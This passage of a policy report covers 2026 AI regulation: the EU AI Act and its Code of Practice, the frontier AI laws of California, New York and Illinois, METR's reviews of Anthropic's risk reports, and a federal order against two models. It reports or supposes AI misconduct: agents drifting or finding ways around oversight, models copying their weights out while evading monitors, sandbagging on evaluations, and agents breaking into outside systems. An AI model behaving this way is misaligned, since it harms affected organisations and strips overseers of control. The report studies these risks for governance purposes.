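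From this problem, they conclude that high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. They based this on legal analysis and did not test any agents. They studied the Act, the draft technical standards of January 2026, the code of practice for general-purpose models and the original Omnibus proposals. Most of the draft standards were confidential, so they inferred from the Act's articles what any standard would have to require.

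Nannini and colleagues argue that the legal consequences depend on how an agent changes. If it selects tools from the tested catalogue or retrieves documents, the original assessment covers this. If it continues to train on new data after the sale, the provider may need a new assessment unless it anticipated and tested this training in the first one. The hardest case is drift, in which an agent combines tools in new ways, builds up memories over many sessions or finds ways around oversight. A provider that cannot detect drift does not know whether the agent still behaves as it did when assessed. Nannini and colleagues conclude that such a provider cannot show that it meets the requirements on logs, oversight, accuracy and robustness, and so cannot lawfully sell the agent.

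The hiring agent could drift in this way if it kept a record of which candidates recruiters had liked. After six months it might favour applicants from one part of town, although nobody had changed the model. The company would find out only if it compared the agent's recent rankings with earlier ones.

The reasoning is sound, but the claim covers only drift that the provider cannot trace. Nannini and colleagues called it "the current legal position" in April 2026, when the high-risk duties had not yet begun. Because the Omnibus delayed those duties, the claim describes the law only from 2 December 2027 for agents in the Annex III uses. They say a provider can comply by saving regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and policies, monitoring its behavior against the original assessment, and reassessing it when the difference passes a set threshold. A company could also simply clear the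 agent's memory after each session.

Providers of some agents may have no way to meet the requirements. Nannini and colleagues say that nobody has published an adequate method for evaluating drift in systems of several interacting agents. If that is right, the requirements would in effect ban high-risk systems of this kind until somebody develops such a method. But Nannini and colleagues also cite a study by Rath that introduced an index of agents' stability and found that drift is measurable, though it does not progress steadily. Providers could also point to Article 8, under which compliance takes account of the state of the art, and argue that the Act does not require measurements that nobody can make.

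The company assesses its own hiring agent, so it could declare the agent compliant and start selling it. The limit would take effect only when an authority examined the evidence and rejected it.

Process duties can therefore limit certain designs, particularly agents that accumulate memories or find new tools without anyone keeping track. They are not full limits on capability, because a company could sell the same agent to summarise meeting notes, and a hiring agent with the same abilities would be lawful if its maker could trace how it changed.

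### What technical standards could settle

Much now depends on harmonised standards, the technical specifications that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, providers that follow it are presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

When Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026, only the draft on quality management had completed its public enquiry. The drafts on risk management, human oversight, cybersecurity, data and bias had not, and the risk management draft had more than 400 requests for reconsideration. The standards bodies aimed to finish by the end of 2026 and had agreed to skip a step for the six most delayed drafts.

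Gardhouse and Oueslati of The Future Society, a policy organisation, want the standards to address agents explicitly. Their priorities are how people can oversee an autonomous agent, how to manage data that an agent collects continuously, and how to judge accuracy when a task has no right answer. The Future Society had earlier concluded that the standards would probably not fully cover the risks from agents.

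*Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation* (Faroldi, 2026) proposes a separate way to assess the risks of agents. Evaluators would write down constraints that the agent must respect and estimate how likely it is to break each one. For example, using invented numbers, they might run the hiring agent on 10,000 mock applications and find that it sends an unapproved message in five cases and looks up an applicant's health in two. If they count the first violation as 1 point and the second as 10, the agent's risk score is 0.0005 × 1 + 0.0002 × 10, or 0.0025 points per application. If a standard set a maximum score, this part of Article 9 would work much like a performance standard.

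### Whether the Act can stretch to cover agents

Faroldi doubts this method can work for every agent. The Act's approach to risk assumes that a system has a defined purpose, that its maker can foresee how people will misuse it, and that someone can estimate the probability and severity of harm. Faroldi argues that general agents meet none of these conditions, because their purpose is whatever the user needs, they can combine actions in ways nobody anticipated, and their own actions change which harms are likely. On this view, better data or more testing will not solve the problem, because it results from the agents' generality.

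Nannini and colleagues, like the Commission, hold that the existing framework covers agents. They advise providers to begin by listing everything the agent does, which data and systems it uses, and whom it affects. Gardhouse and Oueslati take a middle position. They hold that the Act applies to agents in principle but falls short in practice, and that standards and guidance could close the gaps.

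These views differ less than they seem to about the hiring agent. Its purpose is clear, and if it can use only tested tools and cannot send a message without approval, the range of possible harm is much smaller. Faroldi accepts that quantitative risk assessment can work for agents in sufficiently closed settings. He also recommends studying whether Article 9 can work for agents already on the market. That is sensible, but hard to reconcile with the claim that the failure is conceptual.

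The main disagreement is about general agents. Faroldi would eventually govern them more like people, by designing them to understand legal norms and treat them as reasons for action. He acknowledges that this is technically demanding and that observers cannot reliably tell an agent that accepts a norm from one that merely complies. An authority would therefore find it hard to verify that a company had built the right kind of agent. The AI Act's approach is cruder but easier to check. The maker of a general agent must either consistently exclude the sensitive uses or meet the high-risk requirements, which are usually easier to meet if the agent has fewer tools and less freedom to act alone.

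## The EU's duties for the most capable general-purpose models

The requirements for high-risk systems depend on what a product is for. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, so the AI Act also places duties on the company that develops it, whatever its customers build with it. All such companies must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If a model poses "systemic risk", roughly the risk of serious harm across the EU, its developer has four further duties under Article 55.

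### Which models pose systemic risk

Under Article 51, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if it was trained using more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it, and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law.

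The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider. Some criteria concern the model's size, the data and computation used to train it, its kinds of input and output, and how many businesses and people use it. Another is how the model performs in tests, including how autonomously it works and which tools it can use.

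Suppose a company trains a model with 4 × 10^24 operations, 40 percent of the threshold, and then spends months teaching it to run other firms' servers unattended. The Commission could designate this model because of its autonomy and tools. But the company has no duty to notify anyone while the model stays below the threshold, so the Commission or the panel would have to notice it first.

### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

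Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The article does not set a maximum acceptable level of risk.

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, sets out the duties in Article 55 in more detail. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers that do not sign must still show in some other way that they comply with Article 55. Those that sign cannot treat the Code as conclusive proof that they comply.

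Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI, which Soares calls X, signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta did not sign at all. The Commission has promised signatories more trust and told other developers to expect more requests for information, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

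### How a developer decides whether to proceed

A signatory first writes a framework that explains how it will find, measure and control systemic risks. It then lists the risks that its model could pose. The list must include loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. For each risk, the signatory writes scenarios of how the harm could happen.

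Next, the developer writes its own risk tiers. The Code requires the tiers to be measurable, to be based on what the model can do, and to include at least one that the model has not reached. For loss of control, a company might choose tiers like the following invented examples.

| Tier | What the model can do in tests | What the company must then do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finish a day of software work without help | Log everything the model does |
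| 2 | Copy its own parameters to an outside server in at least 10 percent of attempts | Block outside connections unless a person approves them |
| 3 | Do the same while a monitoring system is looking for it | Withhold the model until stronger safeguards exist |

The company must test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including open-ended tests that look for behaviour nobody predicted. It then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, in numbers or in words such as "moderate" and "critical". It must also allow a safety margin, because testers may not have brought out everything the model can do and users may defeat the safeguards.

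Suppose the model copies itself in 14 of 200 attempts, or 7 percent. That is below the 10 percent threshold for Tier 2. But if the company's safety margin halves the threshold to 5 percent, the model counts as Tier 2 and needs that tier's safeguards.

Finally, the company decides whether the risks are acceptable. Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, it may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if they are. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. It must also act if it can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable.

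This duty covers development as well as sale, so it could stop a company from making a model more capable. More often it will lead to extra safeguards, because the framework specifies in advance the safeguards each tier requires. A company that adds them and judges the remaining risk acceptable can continue developing or selling the model.

### A limit the developer sets for itself

The Code did not require the company to choose 10 percent. If the company had chosen 30 percent and halved that to 15, the same model would have stayed in Tier 1.

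A signatory can revise the risk tiers in its framework, but it must record how and why, and give the AI Office the unredacted new version of the framework within five business days. A company that loosened a tier just before a launch would therefore leave evidence of it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it critical that developers define their tiers in advance, but it goes a little too far in saying that they then cannot adjust their tolerance for risk when a release is near.

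The AI Office also receives a report on each model by the time it goes on sale. In the report, the developer must justify its decision to proceed and describe the conditions under which that justification would fail. The developer must also include all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim one.

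The AI Office therefore does not approve a model before release. It may learn of a choice it considers reckless, such as the 30 percent, only when the model is already on sale. While a model stays within tiers that the developer considers acceptable, the Code mostly regulates the developer's process. It limits the model, or its release, when the developer's own tests show that the existing safeguards are not enough.

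### What the Code requires for agents

The Code defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The European Commission refers developers of models used in agents to the Code's passages on autonomous capabilities and agentic use, which cover long-term planning, access to tools and the degree of human oversight. Evaluators must test a model with tools like those it will have in use, so a company cannot rely on tests of a plain chatbot to sell an agent.

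The Code's definition of deception includes detecting an evaluation and deliberately underperforming. Its examples of safeguards include removing training data that might teach a model to misrepresent its reasoning, and protecting other safeguards from subversion by the model. When many agents interact, developers might give each one an identity, use special communication protocols or monitor incidents. Developers can choose other safeguards that are appropriate and robust enough.

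A developer that later gives its model more tools, or more computation to use while it works, must update its report if the change is material. It must complete a new assessment before releasing the change. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

The deadline for an initial incident report depends on the harm. A developer has two days after learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own parameters out of the company. The deadline is 10 days for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

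Gardhouse and Oueslati want the AI Office to explain what counts as adequate protection against loss of control of an agent. They also ask how far a developer must foresee the agents that others will build on its model, and who is responsible for harm that occurs only when several agents interact. Until the AI Office answers, developers have wide discretion over both the tiers and the safeguards, and regulators have little basis for judging either.

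### The power to restrict or recall a model

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, providers generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

The Commission can now demand information under Article 91 and evaluate a model under Article 92, with access to its source code if necessary. A further regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, sets out how developers must provide access and how the Commission conducts cases that may end in a fine. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

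Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a developer comply with certain duties or mitigate a risk, as well as restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can request mitigation only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. The article sets no such condition for a recall, though any measure must be necessary and appropriate. The Commission would presumably still want strong evidence before taking a major product off the market.

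The AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the developer before requesting a measure. If the developer offers to mitigate the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can settle an investigation by promising to change their behaviour.

These powers are a form of release control that applies mainly after release. A company does not need a licence to launch a model, but might later have to withdraw it.

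### What the Commission has done so far

The new powers came days after an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. A recent Anthropic model had also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 31 July, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was talking to both companies.

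The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The Commission did not write to every developer, and it did not name the recipients, as Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) points out.

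In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were under investigation. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises that article, adds that the AI Office sent both companies requests after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. It is unclear whether these requests were the letters of 24 August. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, as saying that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

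On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", which is its strongest power (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But its only known enforcement steps up to early December 2026 are requests for information. No public report describes a measure under Article 93 against any developer, and Euronews reported no finding that OpenAI or Anthropic had broken the Act.

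Four months is too short a time to conclude that the Commission will never use Article 93. Christoph points out that the EU's law on large online platforms led to several investigations but no fines in its first year. Staffing may be a more lasting problem. Soares reports that the AI Office has 38 people in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance, and the Commission has asked for 38 more.

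The EU has also had difficulty getting access to the strongest models. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos for months before the company agreed in June 2026. That month, Pisonero Hernández reported that Anthropic had offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Virkkunen said that access would become mandatory, where necessary, once the new powers applied in August. A company that refuses an evaluation now risks a fine, so the Commission would have more leverage when negotiating access to the next such model.

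### Whether the rules reach the model itself

A model can be recalled under Article 93 only if it is on the EU market, but the summer's incidents happened during testing, which the Act exempts until a model reaches that market. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told Euronews that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape from a test as putting it into service. A Commission official replied that the AI Office would not enforce the Act during testing, but could do so if a model escaped and affected the EU market. Virkkunen considers the existing rules adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

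Scannell's reading of the exemption is better, because losing control of a model does not amount to marketing it. But the Code's signatories have agreed to assess and mitigate risk throughout development, and to stop if the risk is unacceptable. A developer with poor containment could therefore break its commitments under the Code before the Commission clearly had the power to punish it. The exemption would be a weaker defence if the escaped agent ran on a model that was already on sale.

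The other dispute is whether EU rules change models worldwide. Schwab and colleagues summarise Christoph's argument that the rules usually do not. To comply with the EU's privacy law, companies had to rebuild the systems that process personal data, and then had little reason to maintain a weaker version elsewhere. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a company can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers more documents, which costs little once the model is built. Christoph makes an exception for the most capable models if the EU specifies its requirements early enough, because their risks may require changes to the model itself.

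Schwab and colleagues also cite Iradukunda, who argues that the Code's safety measures apply to the model rather than to each product built on it. If so, signatories would apply the Code's standard everywhere, since adapting a model for each market is costly.

Who is right depends on the safeguard. Iradukunda's argument is convincing when a developer removes dangerous material from the training data, because a separate version for another market would require another very expensive training run. The argument is weaker for output filters and restrictions on who may use a model, which a company can switch on in Europe and off elsewhere. Training a finished model to refuse certain requests falls in between, because making a second version this way costs much less than training a new model.

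If a developer decided to stop developing a model, that model would be unavailable in every market. Outsiders will struggle to tell whether the Code has ever caused such a decision, or even a change in training, because developers send their full reports to the AI Office. They have to publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce systemic risk.

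## The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for the companies that train the most capable AI models. Like the EU's Code of Practice, these laws let each company decide how much risk is too much. The legislatures of California and New York had first voted to ban the release of models that were too dangerous, but neither ban survived.

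### The ban that two states dropped

California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have made companies test large models to make sure they did not harm people, as Myrow reported in *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI models* (2024). It would also have prohibited developers from releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon, and a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computation to train. Before training began, the developer would have needed a way to shut the model down completely.

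New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act passed the legislature in June 2025 with nearly the same ban. A large developer could not deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The original thresholds were also 10^26 operations and $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

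Both bans were fairly soft capability limits. If a model could guide somebody through building a weapon, paperwork alone would not make its release lawful. The developer had to remove the ability, add safeguards strong enough to make the remaining risk reasonable, or not release the model. But the developer judged the risk first, without needing any official's approval, and the state's attorney general could argue in court afterwards that it had judged badly. American courts have no experience of deciding whether a model that might help start an epidemic poses an unreasonable risk, though they have long decided such questions about hazards like icy steps and faulty ladders.

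Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since a small specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill didn't take into account whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. These objections don't fully explain his decisions, because SB 53, which he signed a year later, has the same compute threshold and doesn't take the setting into account either. The main difference is that SB 53 requires less. In its analysis of the bill, the California State Assembly called it "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch".

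After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of experts, which published its final report in June 2025. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, then rewrote SB 53 around the group's "trust, but verify" approach, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that pressure from the technology industry weakened SB 53 and that its backers traded away safety and liability provisions. But Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says his company argued for a stronger bill than the one that passed, in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

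In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers rewrite it. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes a memo in which Hochul set out her concerns about the bill and the agreement to amend it. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. The amended text, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, replaced much of the original with California's wording and removed the ban on deployment. One practical argument for copying California was that a developer working in both states can now follow roughly one set of rules, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out.

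### What the three laws require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, but most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", which also have annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The framework must describe the company's capability thresholds, its safeguards and how it secures unreleased models against theft. It must also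 cover the company's internal use of its models.

The developer publishes a shorter report with each new model, including a summary of its risk assessment. It also sends the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The developer must update the framework every year (ZwillGen, 2025).

New York and Illinois built on California's law. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the main addition in Illinois is that developers must hire an independent auditor every year.

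| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 |
| Main duties fall on | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The same | Large frontier developers |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
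| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York's law lost its audit and whistleblower provisions in negotiations; MultiState reports that earlier drafts contained both. The fines also shrank from those in the RAISE Act as first passed, which allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10 percent of the cost of the training computation for a first violation that caused harm, or $10 million for a model that cost $100 million. The figures for the Illinois fines come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), and the state's 72-hour deadline comes from Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party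 audits of frontier AI*.

None of the three laws lets an official refuse a release because the model is dangerous. A California developer could lawfully release a model that gives expert help with weapons and has weak safeguards, provided it disclosed both facts in an accurate report and followed its own framework. The attorney general can seek a fine when a report is missing or materially false. In Illinois, the auditor checks whether the company complies with the law, but an unfavorable audit does not by itself require the company to withdraw a model.

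New York gave a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). But if the office tried to use those rules to ban a model, it would have to explain to a court why it was restoring a ban that the legislature had just removed.

The duty to report incidents is also narrow, despite its short deadlines. In California, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, that counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If a model broke into another company's servers and hurt nobody, its developer could fairly argue that it had nothing to report.

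### How a company's promise becomes law

Before 2026, a company that broke its own published safety policy risked little more than bad publicity. California's SB 53 now requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the developer can be fined for breaking it (California Legislature, *Artificial intelligence models*). New York has the same arrangement, requiring large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks (Davis Polk, 2026).

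These laws can turn a company's own promise to pause into a legal limit on release. Suppose a company's framework says, "We will not release a model that has escaped from our test network until an outside firm has tested the repaired network." In June, a new model escapes, and in July the company releases it without the outside test. The attorney general can now sue without proving that the model is dangerous or that anyone has been harmed, and only has to show that the company promised a test and skipped it. The best feature of these laws is that this is far easier to prove than an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

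The company can also rewrite the promise. If it makes a material change to its framework, SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The invented company could delete the sentence on 1 July, release the model on 2 July, and publish the new framework and the justification on 31 July. In between, the law would forbid it from making materially misleading statements about its compliance. SB 53 sets no standard for the justification, so "Our competitors have released similar models" might be enough.

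A company could also choose to pay the fine. A fine of $1 million is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and 0.01 percent for a company with revenue of $10 billion. Fines for several violations could add up, and companies would want to avoid a lawsuit, but a delay of a few weeks could easily cost a leading developer more.

Making promises enforceable may also lead companies to promise less, because any competent lawyer will prefer "we will consider appropriate measures" to "we will stop". Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, accuses Anthropic of something like this. In a list of criticisms that Mowshowitz reproduces, Calvin writes that the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary safety policy, abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. He adds that Anthropic created a separate, weaker "frontier compliance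 framework" with no binding provisions on the internal use of its models. Amodei defends both changes as necessary for flexibility.

That defence is partly reasonable, because a company can't know in January which tests will make sense in August. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for two dangers, automated AI research and novel biological and chemical weapons. A new threshold is not necessarily looser than the old one, but if the company can change its thresholds whenever it likes, the law will constrain it mainly when it has failed to update a document.

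### Why legislators chose disclosure

Supporters of these laws have a serious argument for leaving so much to the companies. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a legislature may lock in bad rules if it acts early, but harm may occur while it waits for better evidence. The report proposes letting the companies, which have most of the technical expertise, design their own safeguards, while requiring them to disclose the evidence so that government can check it and write better laws later.

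Mandated transparency is also the right start because the technology "changes faster than prescriptive rules can track", according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. A framework can change in a month, while amending a statute usually takes a year or more. The list of critical harms in SB 1047, for example, did not name automated AI research, which a California bill from December 2026 would treat as a catastrophic risk.

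Daniel Didech, a state representative who backed the Illinois law, compared AI with cars, electricity and air travel. He told the Daily Herald that government had built safeguards for each of these technologies rather than banning them or leaving them alone. Air travel is an awkward example because an American airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified the design, and these AI laws include no power of that kind.

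The argument from expertise, like Coglianese and Crum's case for management-based rules, depends on somebody outside the company being able to tell good risk management from bad. California has so far produced little public evidence on whether outsiders can do this. Incident reports to the state are confidential, and the first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027. The most detailed test comes from a company that did more than state law requires.

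### What METR could and could not confirm

Anthropic's August report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) as "low", up from "very low" in February. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published its review in October. No state law required the review, and Anthropic did not use its power to veto or redact it.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling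 out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a rise in risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

So METR could agree with the rating but could not confirm the reasons for it. A rating that rests on limited capability becomes less reliable with every new model, and the public report would have given readers too favourable a view of the monitoring. SB 53 relies on disclosure but lets companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets and public safety, so a document that complies with it could leave the same impression.

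METR had much better access for its next reviews, in November, which covered the risk that AI will speed up AI research beyond anyone's control. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk from the models of mid-July was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If a legal duty depended on such a threshold, an attorney general would have to use evidence held inside the company to prove a crossing that even specialists with extensive access called only plausible.

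The public cannot easily judge for itself. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, out of concern that it could help other developers move faster. That concern is fair, and perhaps even a safety reason. But companies may therefore be least willing to publish the evidence that would be most useful for writing better laws.

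Disclosure did reveal some uncomfortable facts. The August report disclosed an internal model that Anthropic does not plan to release. It also disclosed that filters meant to stop the company's models from helping with biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes. Outsiders would probably not have discovered the filter lapse any other way. An outside review, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), found that the February edition did not adequately support its conclusion, but no law attached any consequence to that finding.

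Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that reviews of this sort can carry much weight. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to AI companies, and has no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot revoke. METR's blunt review a month later counts against the suspicion that social ties would make it lenient, but the point about authority still holds.

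The other objection is that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, as Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to pass them. If so, talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature. This is a particular problem for the Illinois law. From 2028, its auditors can establish whether a company ran the tests it promised, but they may be unable to say whether passing those tests makes a model safe. A ban on unreasonable risk would have the same problem, because a court would need the same methods. Cotra's argument therefore supports disclosure for now, provided that companies publish the underlying evidence as well as their conclusions.

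### The ASSURE Act

On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced Assembly Bill 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, which would rewrite SB 53. Her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) attributes the timing to uncertainty over whether any of the past year's incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, had met SB 53's reporting threshold. As a result, much of what the public knows came from companies' voluntary disclosures.

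The bill would widen the definition of an incident to include such cases. Developers would have to report an incident within 24 hours instead of 15 days, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

It would also cover more companies. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the compute threshold would fall from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, which matches the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The strongest duties would apply to developers that spend over $100 million a year on frontier research and development. This spending test would close a gap in SB 53, most of which does not apply to a laboratory without revenue, even if it has raised billions from investors and however capable its models are.

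The largest change is that the state would assign evaluators to work inside each large developer. Amodei had already proposed embedded evaluators with access like that of employees, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. But under his voluntary scheme, Anthropic invites the evaluators in and could presumably ask them to leave. AB 1 would legally require their presence, which answers Gyges's complaint about authority but not Cotra's about the science. An embedded evaluator could see the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's November report, but would still have to decide what it meant.

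The bill would require developers to assess each frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally or releasing it. It would also expand the definition of catastrophic risk to include recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over building better AI systems. A duty only to assess these threats would be a process obligation, but Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a duty to assess and "address" them. If the final text makes that second duty binding, a developer with a dangerous model would have to change the model or its safeguards before using it, which would restore part of SB 1047.

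AB 1's clearest release control is an emergency power that would let California's Office of Emergency Services order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release. This power reaches further than Article 93 of the EU AI Act, which covers only models already on the market. It would also let an official intervene first, whereas SB 1047 made the developer responsible for holding back a dangerous model and left a court to judge afterwards.

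How often that happened would depend on what counts as an emergency. Bauer-Kahan's office says the orders could help contain a critical safety incident, which suggests that something must already have gone wrong. But Bauer-Kahan told Newsweek that the government could shut models down "if the risks are too high". On that broader reading, the state could stop a model because of an evaluator's findings, before any accident. Even then, AB 1 would not create a licensing system. A developer that had done its assessment could go ahead unless the state intervened, so the state would have to notice the danger and act in time.

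California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is a sponsor of AB 1, and Mowshowitz expects the bill to pass in roughly its present form once lawmakers fix technical problems. A companion bill, SB 27, would let the state limit how fast AI systems become more capable. Congress could override both. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft bill that nobody has formally introduced yet, would block states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models.

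## The US government's 2026 order against two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the federal government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from all customers worldwide. Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, and the Commerce Department instead used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any licensing system for AI models.

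### The voluntary framework

The government became concerned in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Anthropic withheld it from public use. By early May, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos's abilities, and the White House was preparing to become a "gatekeeper" for the strongest models.

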